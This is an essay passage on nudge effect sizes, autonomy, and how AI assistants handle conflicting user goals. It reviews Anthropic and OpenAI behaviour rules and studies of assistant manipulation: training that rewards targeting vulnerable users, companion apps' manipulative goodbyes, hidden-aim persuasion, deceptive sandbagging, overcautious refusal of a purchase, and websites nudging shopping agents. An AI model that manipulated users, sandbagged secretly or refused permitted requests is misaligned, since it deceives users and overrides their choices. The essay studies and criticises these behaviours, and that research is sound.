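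The typical group in the journal trials had 484 people, compared with about 10,000 in the nudge units' trials. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that researchers publish only about one in ten trials that find no significant result. The final version of their article, *RCTs to Scale* (2022), attributes about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

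The comparison leaves out changes to defaults, which government units can rarely make. It is therefore a good guide to the effect of rewording a letter, but not to the effect of automatic enrolment, which can be far larger.

Newer work hasn't settled on one average effect size. *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports a 2025 synthesis by Hu and colleagues of 14 meta-analyses covering 1,638 studies and some 30 million people. The average effect was 0.27, but it fell to almost exactly zero after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. Hu and colleagues warn that such corrections can overcorrect. Nudges that change the structure of a choice had the largest average effect, at 0.40, though the difference from other kinds wasn't reliable. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) also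 reports no evidence of effectiveness for climate-related behaviour after adjusting for publication bias.

*Generalizability of choice architecture interventions* (Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) treats the variation in nudge effects as more important than the average. It reports one estimate that puts 95 percent of effects between −0.92 and 1.08, and compares this to a sleeping pill that adds eight minutes a night on average but could add 108 minutes or take away 92. In one meta-analysis, even among studies of defaults, 17 percent found no effect and 3.5 percent found the opposite of what the researchers intended. In a study of bowel examinations, people who received an appointment by post were much less likely to attend than people who had to book their own.

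On this evidence, a designer should expect a letter or reminder to change the behaviour of one or two people in a hundred, and a default to affect more people. She should also test the nudge where she plans to use it, because neither its success elsewhere nor the average effect of hundreds of other nudges reliably predicts how well it will work there.

### What a small effect means for autonomy

Dung thinks the decreased harm objection, which says that nudges barely threaten autonomy if they barely work, is probably wrong. He argues that when a nudge has weaker effects, its benefits shrink in proportion, but the moral reasons against it shrink by less. A doctor who slants her account of an operation breaks a duty of honesty even if her patient isn't swayed. A government that hides its methods from voters is still being secretive even if those methods have little effect. Dung also imagines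 a nudge that costs nothing and predictably has no effect. He thinks that if trying to influence people by irrational means is wrong, using this nudge would still be somewhat wrong, though less so than if it could succeed.

Dung's argument is convincing about dishonesty and secrecy but weaker about the loss of autonomy itself. If someone would have renewed her savings plan anyway, a reminder explains little or nothing about her renewal, so on Enoch's account it reduces her autonomy little or not at all. A nudge that changes fewer people's choices then reduces the autonomy of fewer people, roughly in proportion.

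Renewing a plan is a yes-or-no choice, so an average effect of 1.4 points means that about 14 more people in 1,000 renewed. The nudge changed the decision of each of those 14 people, and whether they lost much autonomy depends on how it did so. Someone who had forgotten the deadline got a useful reminder, while someone who misread the letter as an order may have lost a good deal of autonomy. The average is the same in both cases, so a small average doesn't show that everyone lost only a little autonomy.

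The averages also leave out people's goals, because a positive effect in these studies means only that people moved in the direction the researchers intended. A nudge with a small effect may serve autonomy better than one with a large effect. Suppose the employer finds a milder version of his savings default that still brings in 200 of the people who want to save but none of those who don't. The number of savers would rise by 200 instead of 300, so a meta-analysis would record a smaller effect. But matches would rise from 660 to 860, twice the improvement the original default produced. Dung allows for this by setting aside cases where a nudge is less effective because it fails to move people who wouldn't have benefited.

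Small effects make it much harder to check whom a nudge has helped. An employer would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the original default's rise in matches, from 660 to 760 per 1,000, at the usual significance level. If a letter moves only 14 people in 1,000, again with two-thirds of them going towards their goals, matches rise by about 5 in 1,000. Detecting that would take roughly 160,000 people in each group, about 16 times as many as in a typical trial by the nudge units. For most letters and reminders, then, a designer will never be able to confirm from behaviour alone that they served people's goals, and will have to ask recipients what they want before deciding who should get one.

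## How an AI assistant can help a user whose goals conflict

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude can ask each user what she wants, which someone sending a million reminder letters can't do. It may also draw on earlier conversations, and it can increasingly act for her, for instance by searching online shops and paying with her saved card. It could therefore tailor its help to her goals much better than a pension default can. But it could also steer her without her noticing, because she doesn't see the answers it could have given instead.

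### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their assistants

Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, each publish a document describing how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's current document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, January 2026), lists five things Claude should attend to when someone gives it a task: the person's immediate desires, final goals, unstated standards, autonomy and wellbeing. If a programmer asks Claude to fix a bug, her immediate desire is to fix that bug, but her final goal is a working program, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices. If she wants the bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then respect her autonomy and do it her way.

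The list doesn't rank these five things, and Claude is supposed to balance them when they conflict. Askell and Carlsmith add that Claude shouldn't assume too much about what a user "really" wants, and should ask when a request is truly ambiguous. They also accept people relying on Claude in ways they "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but someone who has said she wants to become a better programmer probably does.

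This standard is a form of hypothetical consent, so Claude has to guess what the user would say. How often she uses Claude is a poor guide to her answer. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied people who treat chatbots as authorities on personal questions, such as whether to quit a job. For part of the study, they analysed 140,000 prompts that 52 people had donated from their chat histories. These participants were often unaware that they used chatbots this way, and said they were dissatisfied with it once they saw the analysis.

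Askell and Carlsmith also limit how Claude may influence people. It may use evidence, demonstrations, good arguments, and appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant. It may not manipulate people, which they define as influencing them through illegitimate means that bypass their "rational agency". This definition doesn't cover the false countdown timer, but a separate rule against creating false impressions does. Read strictly, these rules also exclude most nudges that the user hasn't asked for, since a default is neither evidence nor an argument. One reason for this strictness is that Claude talks with so many people. If it nudged them all towards its own views, it could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

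OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five underlying values, including faithfulness to human intent and human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The revision also explains how the model should use memories and past conversations to understand what people intend. OpenAI had already asked models, in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025), not to steer users "with an agenda" and to help them make their own best decisions.

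Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the new passage most relevant to conflicting goals. The passage warns against both models that follow instructions only literally and a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". For example, if a user might later regret sending an angry email, the model can mention this and help her think it over, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she would decide as a decision she has already made. The passage is clearer than Anthropic's "endorse on reflection", which describes what Claude should predict but not how far it may act on the prediction.

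Anthropic warns in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the constitution's ideals. Constantin reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email is a fairly easy case, since few people would mind being asked a question before they send one.

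### Steering the user or questioning her

Some researchers want assistants to nudge, within limits. In *Choice Engines and Paternalistic AI* (2024), Sunstein argues that AI could help consumers who lack information or who keep making choices that harm them later. Such an assistant might put the car that is cheapest to run at the top of its list. Because consumers care about different things, Sunstein insists that they keep considerable freedom of choice. He also warns that self-interested companies could use the same technology to exploit people's biases.

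In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, the philosopher Philipp Koralus (2025) argues that this kind of help threatens autonomy once AI supplies it on a large scale. He thinks people must either try to handle decisions that are too complex for them or let an assistant arrange their choices in ways that someone else controls. He proposes an assistant that questions the user, as Socrates did, so that she reaches her own judgement.

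Asking questions would suit Thomas, who can't decide about his operation. An assistant could ask what he hopes to be able to do afterwards and which risks he fears most. His answers might help him form a preference that is really his. Asking questions seems less useful against temptation. The woman who can't resist cake already knows her reasons for refusing it, and may find it tiring to recite them. Questions can also steer a user, depending on what they draw attention to.

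A trial of a chatbot for career planning shows how hard it is to get an assistant to question people well. Harari (2026), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, audited 17,930 turns of the chatbot's conversations with users. People randomly assigned to the chatbot ended up less committed to their career plans, and more doubtful, than people who went through the same programme as a written survey. But this is weak evidence against Koralus, because the chatbot hardly did what he recommends. It was instructed to challenge people gently and not to flatter them, but it almost never challenged them and praised them in half of its turns. More doubt may also be a good result for someone with a poor plan.

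Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human–AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, discuss the conflict between a user's present and future selves. An assistant that gives her whatever she wants now may leave her worse off later, but one that serves her future self may override what she wants today. They add that a user and her assistant influence each other over months of conversation, so the assistant may have helped create the preferences it is now trying to serve, a problem a cafeteria director rarely faces. If it has recommended a savings plan for six months, her enthusiasm for saving is poor evidence that the plan was right for her.

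### A jacket at eleven at night

On Sunday afternoon, a user asks her assistant to help her stop shopping online late at night. On Tuesday at 11 pm, she asks it to find her a waterproof jacket for under $150 and buy it. She may be giving in to temptation, or she may have decided on Monday that Sunday's plan was silly. She may still want to stop shopping at night but also need a jacket for a hike this weekend because her old one leaks. Or she may never have worked out whether "shopping" includes things she needs. The assistant can't tell from her request which of these is true.

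The table compares five ways the assistant could respond. Non-alienation has two columns because it depends on why she is asking.

| Response | Sovereignty | Non-alienation if she is giving in | Non-alienation if she needs the jacket | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply silently | Kept on Tuesday, but Sunday's request has no effect | Poor | Good | No lie, but she may think the assistant is still helping her |
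| Refuse | Lost, as far as the assistant is concerned | Good, unless she buys it elsewhere | Poor | Open |
| Remind her, then comply | Kept | Good only if the reminder changes her mind | Good | Open |
| Apply a delay she agreed to | Kept, if she can override it | Usually good | Good, if she can override it | Open |
| Secretly return poor results | Lost without her knowing | Uncertain | Poor | Deceptive |

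Silent compliance has some support in the published rules. Under the October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), an instruction replaces an earlier one from the same person if the two contradict each other. Mowshowitz finds that the revision left the system for deciding which instructions apply fundamentally unchanged. But if Tuesday's request cancels Sunday's, nobody could ask an assistant for help with a temptation, because giving in would always cancel the request for help. It makes more sense to read Sunday's request as being about how to handle requests like Tuesday's, so that the two don't contradict each other. The 2025 version allows this reading because, under it, models were to consider the intent behind instructions and assume that earlier context still matters where that is plausible.

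If the assistant refuses, it treats "help me stop" as "stop me", which she didn't say. Refusing resembles Enoch's son taking away the dessert, but is milder because she can still order the jacket from the shop's website herself. Refusal would be easier to defend if she had explicitly asked for it and could withdraw the request, as with the man who gives his partner the key to the candy cabinet.

A reminder respects her final say and takes about ten seconds. The assistant could mention that she asked on Sunday for help with late-night shopping, and ask whether to order the jacket now or wait until morning. She can say she is going hiking and get the jacket, or drop the plan if she has changed her mind about it. But she probably hasn't forgotten her request, and reminders are less promising against temptation than against forgetting.

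To set up the delay, suppose the assistant asked on Sunday how to treat late requests, and she chose to have any order placed after 10 pm wait until 9 am unless she says "buy it now". On Tuesday it finds the jackets, shows her the best one, and holds the order. The jacket would take a couple of days to arrive anyway, so at 11 pm she is probably tempted by the pleasure of ordering it, which the delay postpones. On Enoch's account, she would also lose less autonomy than if someone else had imposed the wait, because her own decision on Sunday explains it. But her size could sell out overnight. The override is also hard to get right. Saying three words is so easy that the delay may work little better than a reminder, but a much harder override could leave her without a jacket for her trip.

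Finally, the assistant could tell her that it found nothing suitable in her size. If she then goes to bed, she has done what she wanted on Sunday, and anyone counting her purchases would record a success. But the assistant has given her a false belief, which is manipulation on nearly every account. The lie might not even work, because she could buy one of the bad jackets or spend an hour looking for a better one, which she wanted to avoid. Askell and Carlsmith forbid Claude to do this. They call it deceptive sandbagging, which means giving a worse answer while implying that it is the best one available. Claude may decline part of a task, but it has to say so. If the user discovered the deception, she would have good reason to distrust every later search, including one for a doctor.

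If she agreed on Sunday to a delay, the assistant should therefore apply it. If she only asked for help in general terms, it should remind her and then do as she says. It can suggest setting up a delay for next time, but Wednesday afternoon would be a better time to do so than 11 pm.

### The same request without Sunday's

If she had never asked for help, silent compliance would be the right response instead of a poor one. The assistant should check her size and the total price, as it would with any purchase, and then buy the jacket. The 2025 version of the Spec treated spending a user's money as a side effect that models had to control. According to Mowshowitz, the revised Spec lets users explicitly override that rule, so someone who finds even these checks annoying can turn them off.

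Refusing or delaying the order would hold her to a rule she never accepted. Asking "It's late, are you sure?" presumes that buying clothes at 11 pm is a lapse, though it seems gentler. She may work evenings and have no other time to shop. Secretly returning poor results would be as dishonest as before, and the assistant couldn't even claim to serve a goal she had expressed.

The assistant's decision is harder if it has other evidence. Suppose her order history shows that she returned six of the last eight things she bought after 10 pm. She may regret these purchases, or she may order two sizes of everything and send one back. Under OpenAI's new passage, the assistant can raise the matter but can't act on its guess. The best time to raise it would be during the day, when she isn't in the middle of buying something, and the assistant should accept her answer if she declines help.

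An exception is information that bears on the purchase. If she mentioned an hour ago that she can't pay her rent this month, the assistant should remind her before it spends the $150. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to volunteer information when it has good reason to think the user would want it, and most people would want this reminder. If she still says yes, the assistant should buy the jacket, since the decision concerns her own life and money.

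### A procedure for assistants

The two versions of the case suggest a procedure for users who say that they want help with a temptation.

1. Ask what she wants to happen when she goes against her goal. In this case, the assistant should also ask what counts as late, and whether the goal covers groceries, presents or things she needs that week.
2. Agree on a rule and keep it where she can read it. She might decide that any order over $30 placed between 10 pm and 7 am has to wait until 9 am, except for medicine and travel tickets.
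3. Remind her openly whenever the rule applies. The assistant should mention that she made the rule, and shouldn't also rearrange the search results to put her off.
4. Let her override the rule in one sentence, without giving a reason.
5. Review the rule with her after a few weeks, at a time of day when it doesn't apply.

OpenAI suggested something similar in 2025 for tasks that an assistant carries out on its own, such as booking a trip. The user and the assistant agree on a written scope that sets out what the assistant may do, how much it may spend and when it must stop. The assistant mustn't exceed the scope, even if that seems best for the user. This is a good principle for a shopping rule too, so an assistant with permission to hold orders at night shouldn't start holding them in the afternoon because it has noticed that she also shops then.

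Overriding the rule once is different from ending it. On Sunday, she could set the rule to end only the morning after she asks to end it, like the 24 hours' notice for the candy cabinet. Some users, such as people who gamble, will want no override at all. The assistant can help them set up a block with their bank or the betting site. Such a block is a commitment device with the usual risks, and the assistant shouldn't impose one on users who asked only for help.

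Without the review, a rule can easily outlast the goal it was meant to serve. Suppose the assistant held 12 orders in a month. She let 7 of them go, confirmed 3 in the morning, and overrode the rule for the other 2. Whether this shows the rule is working depends on what happens at 9 am if she does nothing. If held orders lapse, the 7 may include things she wanted and forgot about, so the assistant should list them and ask whether she misses any. If held orders go through automatically, she may have bought things she no longer wanted but forgot to cancel. If she had confirmed 11 of the 12, the rule would be taking up her time while barely changing what she buys.

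The procedure doesn't suit someone with no settled goal. If she says on Sunday that she can't decide whether her shopping is a problem, a rule about orders would partly answer that question for her. Koralus's approach is better here. The assistant could ask what she enjoys about shopping at night and what bothers her about it, and leave the matter open if she does.

### Who decides what is good for the user

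Under this procedure the user chooses the goal, but the developer still has a lot of influence because it decides when the assistant offers help, which rule the assistant suggests first, and which habits the assistant treats as possible problems. For example, an assistant that asks people about late-night shopping but never about working late reflects someone's view of how people should live.

OpenAI is wary of this role. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that training models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society would mean adjudicating morality "at a very broad level". But the 2025 version of the Spec told models to assume, without evidence to the contrary, that users weakly prefer self-actualisation, kindness and truth. Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom about being a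 good presence in someone's life, which treats flattery and enabling unhealthy patterns as corrosive. These are mild assumptions about what is good for people, and an assistant probably can't do without any, but users should at least be able to read and change them. Constantin reports that most rules in the new Spec are defaults that users and developers can change.

Commercial interests are a bigger worry than the developers' ideals. In March 2026, OpenAI said it was committed to optimising responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. But other companies build their own assistants on OpenAI's models, and their instructions take priority over the user's. The 2025 version gives the example of a shop's assistant that steers customers towards the shop's own products. OpenAI expected developers who impose overly restrictive rules to be less competitive. That may be true of restrictions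 that users notice, but a shop whose assistant quietly ignored Sunday's request would probably sell more jackets. A user who wants help with shopping would therefore do better with an assistant that doesn't belong to a shop. Even then, she has no say in how its developer runs it, so Schmidt's concern about power that people don't control still applies.

### When reminders become nagging

A reminder that helps once may be irritating by the tenth time, and an assistant can repeat it indefinitely. The career trial suggests that repeated prompting could also do harm. People made each decision once in the written survey, but the chatbot asked again when they hesitated, and Harari found that the people it pressed most ended up the most doubtful. Because they were already hesitating, they may have been heading for more doubt anyway. Still, together with the worse results for the whole chatbot group,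 this finding is a good reason for an assistant not to ask the same question twice.

OpenAI warned in 2025 that asking users to confirm trivial actions could teach them to confirm everything automatically. Askell and Carlsmith also consider it a fault to check in more than necessary on simple tasks. So the assistant should remind the user at most once per purchase and accept her answer without a second question or a disappointed remark. Going further would pressure her, like the teenager who nags his parents for a phone. She should also be able to choose how often it reminds her. If she overrides the rule five nights in a row, the assistant should stop reminding her and ask the next day whether she still wants it.

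### Whether Sunday should outrank Tuesday

A critic could say that the procedure favors what the user wanted on Sunday over what she wants on Tuesday. She was calm on Sunday, but she may also have just opened her credit card bill and felt guilty. On Tuesday she may know something she didn't know on Sunday, such as that her old jacket leaks. The present-bias model doesn't determine which day's preference should prevail.

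A judgement doesn't gain authority from being made calmly, either. Suppose a woman has always found it hard to spend money on herself and wishes she could. Late one night, after a glass of wine, she asks her assistant to order a good winter coat and not to let her talk herself out of it. A few days later, she calmly tells it to return the coat because her old one will do for another year. The late-night request may fit her deep commitments better, and an assistant that always favoured the calmer judgement would reinforce the reluctance she wants to overcome.

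Sunday's request in the shopping case matters for a different reason. The user foresaw requests like Tuesday's and told the assistant how to treat them, and her request on Tuesday didn't mention the rule. If she had written on Tuesday that she knew about the rule and wanted the jacket anyway, she would have dealt with the conflict herself, and the assistant should have ordered it without a reminder. The woman with the coat also foresaw, on Tuesday, that she would try to talk herself out of keeping it, so on Sunday the assistant should remind her of what she said and then return the coat if she still wants it to.

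In both cases, the earlier request justifies a reminder or a short delay, but not blocking what the user wants now. This gives the earlier request a small advantage, without which an assistant couldn't help anyone resist temptation. Someone who thinks present wishes should always prevail would reject that advantage, but they can decline to make a rule.

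## What studies show about assistants that steer their users

An assistant that holds a jacket order until morning is following a rule its user made. But assistants can steer people towards things they never chose, such as a longer chat, a particular product or a higher opinion of themselves. Researchers have begun to measure this influence in experiments and real conversations.

### How an assistant differs from a cafeteria

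An assistant can adapt to each user and answer her objections, whereas a cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level does the same for every diner and doesn't press those who walk past. If a user says she can't afford to save 3 percent of her pay, the assistant can suggest 1 percent, and if she mentions her children, it can ask how she will pay for their education. Next month it may remember which argument worked. Millions of people may use the same model, so even a slight tendency to favour one answer can change a great many choices.

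The same abilities can make an assistant more helpful than a fixed nudge. A default savings rate applies equally to employees with and without high-interest debts, but an assistant can ask an employee about her debts before suggesting a rate.

An assistant may also influence its users in ways nobody chose. Carolyn, the cafeteria director in *Nudge*, knows where she put the desserts, but a company that trains an assistant on people's ratings may not know how the assistant has learned to get good ratings.

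### How training on approval can produce steering

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to train assistants. People rate or compare a model's answers, and the company uses these judgments to train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answers people will like. The company then trains the assistant to give answers that the preference model scores highly.

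People usually rate an answer before they know how it will turn out. Suppose a user wants to send her sister an angry message. The assistant could ask what she hopes the message will achieve, or it could tell her she is completely right and draft something devastating. She may prefer the second answer when she reads it and regret it only when her sister stops speaking to her, but by then the company has her thumbs-up. If enough users do the same, the preference model learns to score agreement and ready-made scripts highly, and the assistant produces more of them, even though nobody at the company intended this.

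*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) found that language models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 percent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while treating the others properly.

Some invented figures show why training can favour egging on only the vulnerable users. Suppose that 20 in every 1,000 users enjoy being egged on. An honest answer gets a thumbs-up from 70 percent of these users and 70 percent of the other 980. An answer that eggs people on gets one from 90 percent of the 20 but only 40 percent of the 980. Honest answers for everyone get 700 thumbs-up, and egging everyone on gets 410. But a model that can tell the two groups apart can egg on only the 20 and get 704. Training rewards even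 this small gain. The behaviour is also hard to catch, because an auditor who reads 50 random conversations has more than a one-in-three chance of missing the vulnerable users.

Real training uses more than raw approval, and the evidence from it is less alarming. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited an assistant to take over a user's judgement, and collected 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Picking the answers it scored highest barely changed the share that took over the user's judgement, so this preference model gave the assistant little incentive either to make people's decisions for them or to avoid doing so.

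### Whether nudging by AI is worse for autonomy

Fritzen (2023) argues in *AI-Nudging and Individual Autonomy* that AI makes nudging a greater threat to autonomy. In her account, autonomous people can set, pursue and revise their own goals. A hidden nudge wrongs them, and the wrong is worse when they come to depend on the nudge.

She thinks AI makes both more likely. People can't follow the calculations behind a recommendation, and they are so used to the technology that they no longer notice it. AI can also fit a nudge to each person's weaknesses. For instance, a personalised version of Save More Tomorrow might use data showing that one employee gambles and another fears any risk. A few companies control AI, which can refine its nudges as it collects more data and which reaches people through most of the screens they use.

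Fritzen objects to AI that covertly guides people, even when they like the result. In her example, Maria books a trip to Paris and keeps seeing targeted adverts for the Louvre. She may enjoy the Louvre, but she might have preferred somewhere quirkier, such as the postal museum. If she had chosen that herself and regretted it, she would at least have learned something. Fritzen concludes that the law should forbid all such AI, even if it is benign.

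The best reply is that people can rely on guidance without losing control of their goals. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone who uses GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars has lost a skill but can still go where she wants. In their view, deferring to an assistant disempowers people only if it distorts their beliefs, leads them to value judgements that aren't really theirs, or makes them act against their values. Maria could ask an assistant for unusual museums and discover one she would never have found alone, while a guidebook that recommended only the Louvre would have harmed her as much as the adverts.

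Fritzen considers a version of this reply, that people should be free to rely on AI if they wish, and answers that AI can impair autonomy on an unprecedented scale. That is a good reason to worry about covert guidance, but it doesn't show what is wrong with help that a user knowingly asked for and can stop. Fritzen also doesn't distinguish between hiding how a nudge works and hiding what it is for. Few patients could explain how their doctor reached a diagnosis, but they can usually tell what the doctor is trying to achieve. Similarly, a user needs to know whether her assistant is designed to find her a good museum or sell her a ticket, and she can know this without understanding its calculations.

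The evidence on personalisation is also mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which messages tailored to people's psychology were significantly more persuasive and another in which tailoring made little difference. The concern that a few companies hold the power to steer users is harder to answer, since users can't easily check what their assistant's developer has trained it to do.

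### What happened in 1.5 million conversations

The largest study of real use so far is by Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, about 60 percent of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had other Claude models read and classify the conversations, looking for signs that a conversation could give a user false beliefs, replace her value judgements with Claude's, or lead her to act against her values.

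A severe risk of false beliefs appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations. The other two kinds of severe risk were rarer. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 percent of those about software. Signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief appeared in about one in 2,100 conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in about one in 5,600.

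One group of about 50 conversations closely resembles the example of the sister. Users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted or coached them to write. Many regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Nobody had tricked these users, and they had typically asked Claude what to say. They kept their sovereignty because they decided whether to send the messages, but the messages didn't express what they cared about.

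The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average only when users seemed to have judged or acted against their own values, probably because many of them had noticed and said so. User ratings are therefore a poor way to detect problems that users haven't noticed.

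These rates are rough. The classifier's ratings were within one level of human raters' more than 95 percent of the time, but the scale had only four levels, from none to severe. The researchers also saw each conversation separately, so they could have missed a user who regretted a message the next morning but never told Claude. Some users who asked for a script may also have got exactly the words they wanted.

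### Companion apps and goodbyes

Steering is easier to see in companion apps, which offer users an artificial friend or partner and often earn more the longer people stay. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o chat briefly with six popular apps and then say goodbye, 200 times in each. Across five of the apps, 37.4 percent of replies to these goodbyes used a tactic the researchers classed as emotional manipulation, ranging from 13.5 percent in Chai to 59 percent in PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, used none of these tactics, which suggests that companies can avoid them.

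The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Some replies are mild, such as "You're leaving already?", which a human friend might well say. Others are harder to excuse, such as one in which the companion pretends to grab the user's arm.

The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults, who chatted with a companion built on GPT-4 for 15 minutes before saying goodbye. After an ordinary farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 messages. When the companion replied, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Curiosity explained part of this effect, but enjoyment did not. The other four tactics also kept people longer, but had smaller effects.

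The hook also provoked the least resentment. In a later experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the replies and rated the app. People rated the hook more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but those who read it were no more likely to say they would quit the app or criticise it to others. A company that monitored only complaints would therefore have no reason to remove its most effective tactic.

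However, the people in the chat experiment said goodbye because the researchers told them to. Some may have been happy to keep talking, so the extra 82 seconds don't show how much the hook kept people from doing what they preferred. In a real app, a user may say goodbye because she has to get up for work.

### Experiments with hidden aims

Other researchers have given an assistant a secret aim and measured whether people's views move towards it. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Participants rated their view on a question of public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100, then either discussed it with the model or read one-sided information cards. The researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics in some conversations, and in others gave it a covert goal but told it not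 to deceive anyone. Afterwards, participants could commit to acting on their view, including with money.

The model could change both beliefs and behaviour, though the results varied between subjects and countries. The researchers acknowledge that some of the change may have come from good arguments. Because the model had a covert goal in every conversation, the results show what it can do when instructed, not how it affects people who simply ask it for advice.

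*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) used more everyday questions, such as whether to start investing. Its 1,035 participants in the United States and Britain discussed a question with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. Depending on the group, GPT-4o had a harmful hidden aim, a hidden aim meant to benefit people, or no hidden aim. Participants rated a related statement before and after the conversation, such as "investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high". A smaller trial with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 people produced almost identical changes in belief.

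The researchers also asked language models to predict how far each person's belief would move. The predictions correlated with the real changes at about 0.3 to 0.5, where 1 would be perfect, so they accounted for at most a quarter of the variation. Some models consistently predicted too much change and others too little. A developer who relies on these predictions in safety testing may therefore badly misjudge how much a conversation will influence people.

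### Counting manipulative tactics

Scoring transcripts for manipulative tactics would be much cheaper than recruiting thousands of people. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models this way in 1,000 four-turn scenarios, such as choosing a product or planning a career. The scenarios gave the assistant an objective that the user couldn't see. GPT-4o played the user and scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 tactics, including flattery, false urgency and emotional blackmail.

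Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points out of a possible 150, significantly more than the other nine models. GPT-5.4 wasn't among them, although it ranked second for general ability among the models with a ranking, so a highly capable model need not score badly. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed its tactics markedly when the researchers gave it either harmful or benign instructions, so a company that builds a product on the model can make its behavior better or worse.

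The simulated users resisted less when the assistant used more manipulation, with a correlation of −0.89 across averages for each model and type of scenario. Experiments with people don't support such a simple relationship. Akbulut and colleagues found that how often Gemini used manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict whether it changed people's minds. Shen and colleagues tested four existing methods of detecting manipulation and found that none produced scores that tracked how much people's beliefs changed.

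The most likely explanation is that GPT-4o is a poor stand-in for a person. It also rated both the tactics and the resistance, so it may have marked a user as giving in partly because it had detected manipulation. Counting tactics is still worthwhile, since an assistant shouldn't invent a deadline even if nobody believes it. But one subtle suggestion may influence a user more than ten clumsy attempts at flattery, so a low count doesn't mean that an assistant has little influence.

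### What people notice

In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people eleven scenarios to study which steering tactics they could spot. Each scenario had a neutral reply and one containing a dark pattern, a manipulative or deceptive way of steering users. Participants readily noticed obvious bias, sales pitches, intrusive questions and false claims of authority. They often took flattery, politeness and long-windedness for ordinary chatbot behaviour, especially when they were concentrating on a task or doubted their own judgement. A few preferred the manipulative reply because it was comforting or entertaining. Participants disagreed about whether to blame the company, the model or the user.

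In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built a chat window that labels manipulative tactics as they occur, highlights the wording and explains what hidden aim it may serve. They tested it on 488 people seeking advice from a model with a harmful hidden aim. People who saw the labels shifted their beliefs towards that aim 78 percent less than people who didn't. In an earlier interview study, one participant said the labels put a name to a feeling that "it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how".

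This effect is much larger than most researchers have found when they disclose a default. One reason may be that people who learn about a pension default often don't object to its purpose, whereas these participants learned that the adviser was working against them. The experiment was also an easy test of the interface, because every adviser had a harmful aim. In ordinary use, some warnings would be false, and people might start to distrust good advice. Still, the result weakens Fritzen's assumption that influence by AI has to stay hidden.

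### When a website nudges the assistant

An assistant that shops for a user can itself be nudged. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that operate websites by reading the screen and clicking. The researchers ran 3,600 shopping trips in a simulated online grocery, using three pairs of larger and smaller models: GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. On each trip, the agent chose one of two products in six categories, such as milk and pasta. The shop either showed the products neutrally, preselected one of them, or labelled one as having the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers varied which product the nudge favoured, so an agent that ignored the nudge would pick that product half the time.

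| | No step-by-step reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | About 50% | About 50% |
| Preselected product | 92% | 86% |
| Satisfaction label | 96% | 98% |

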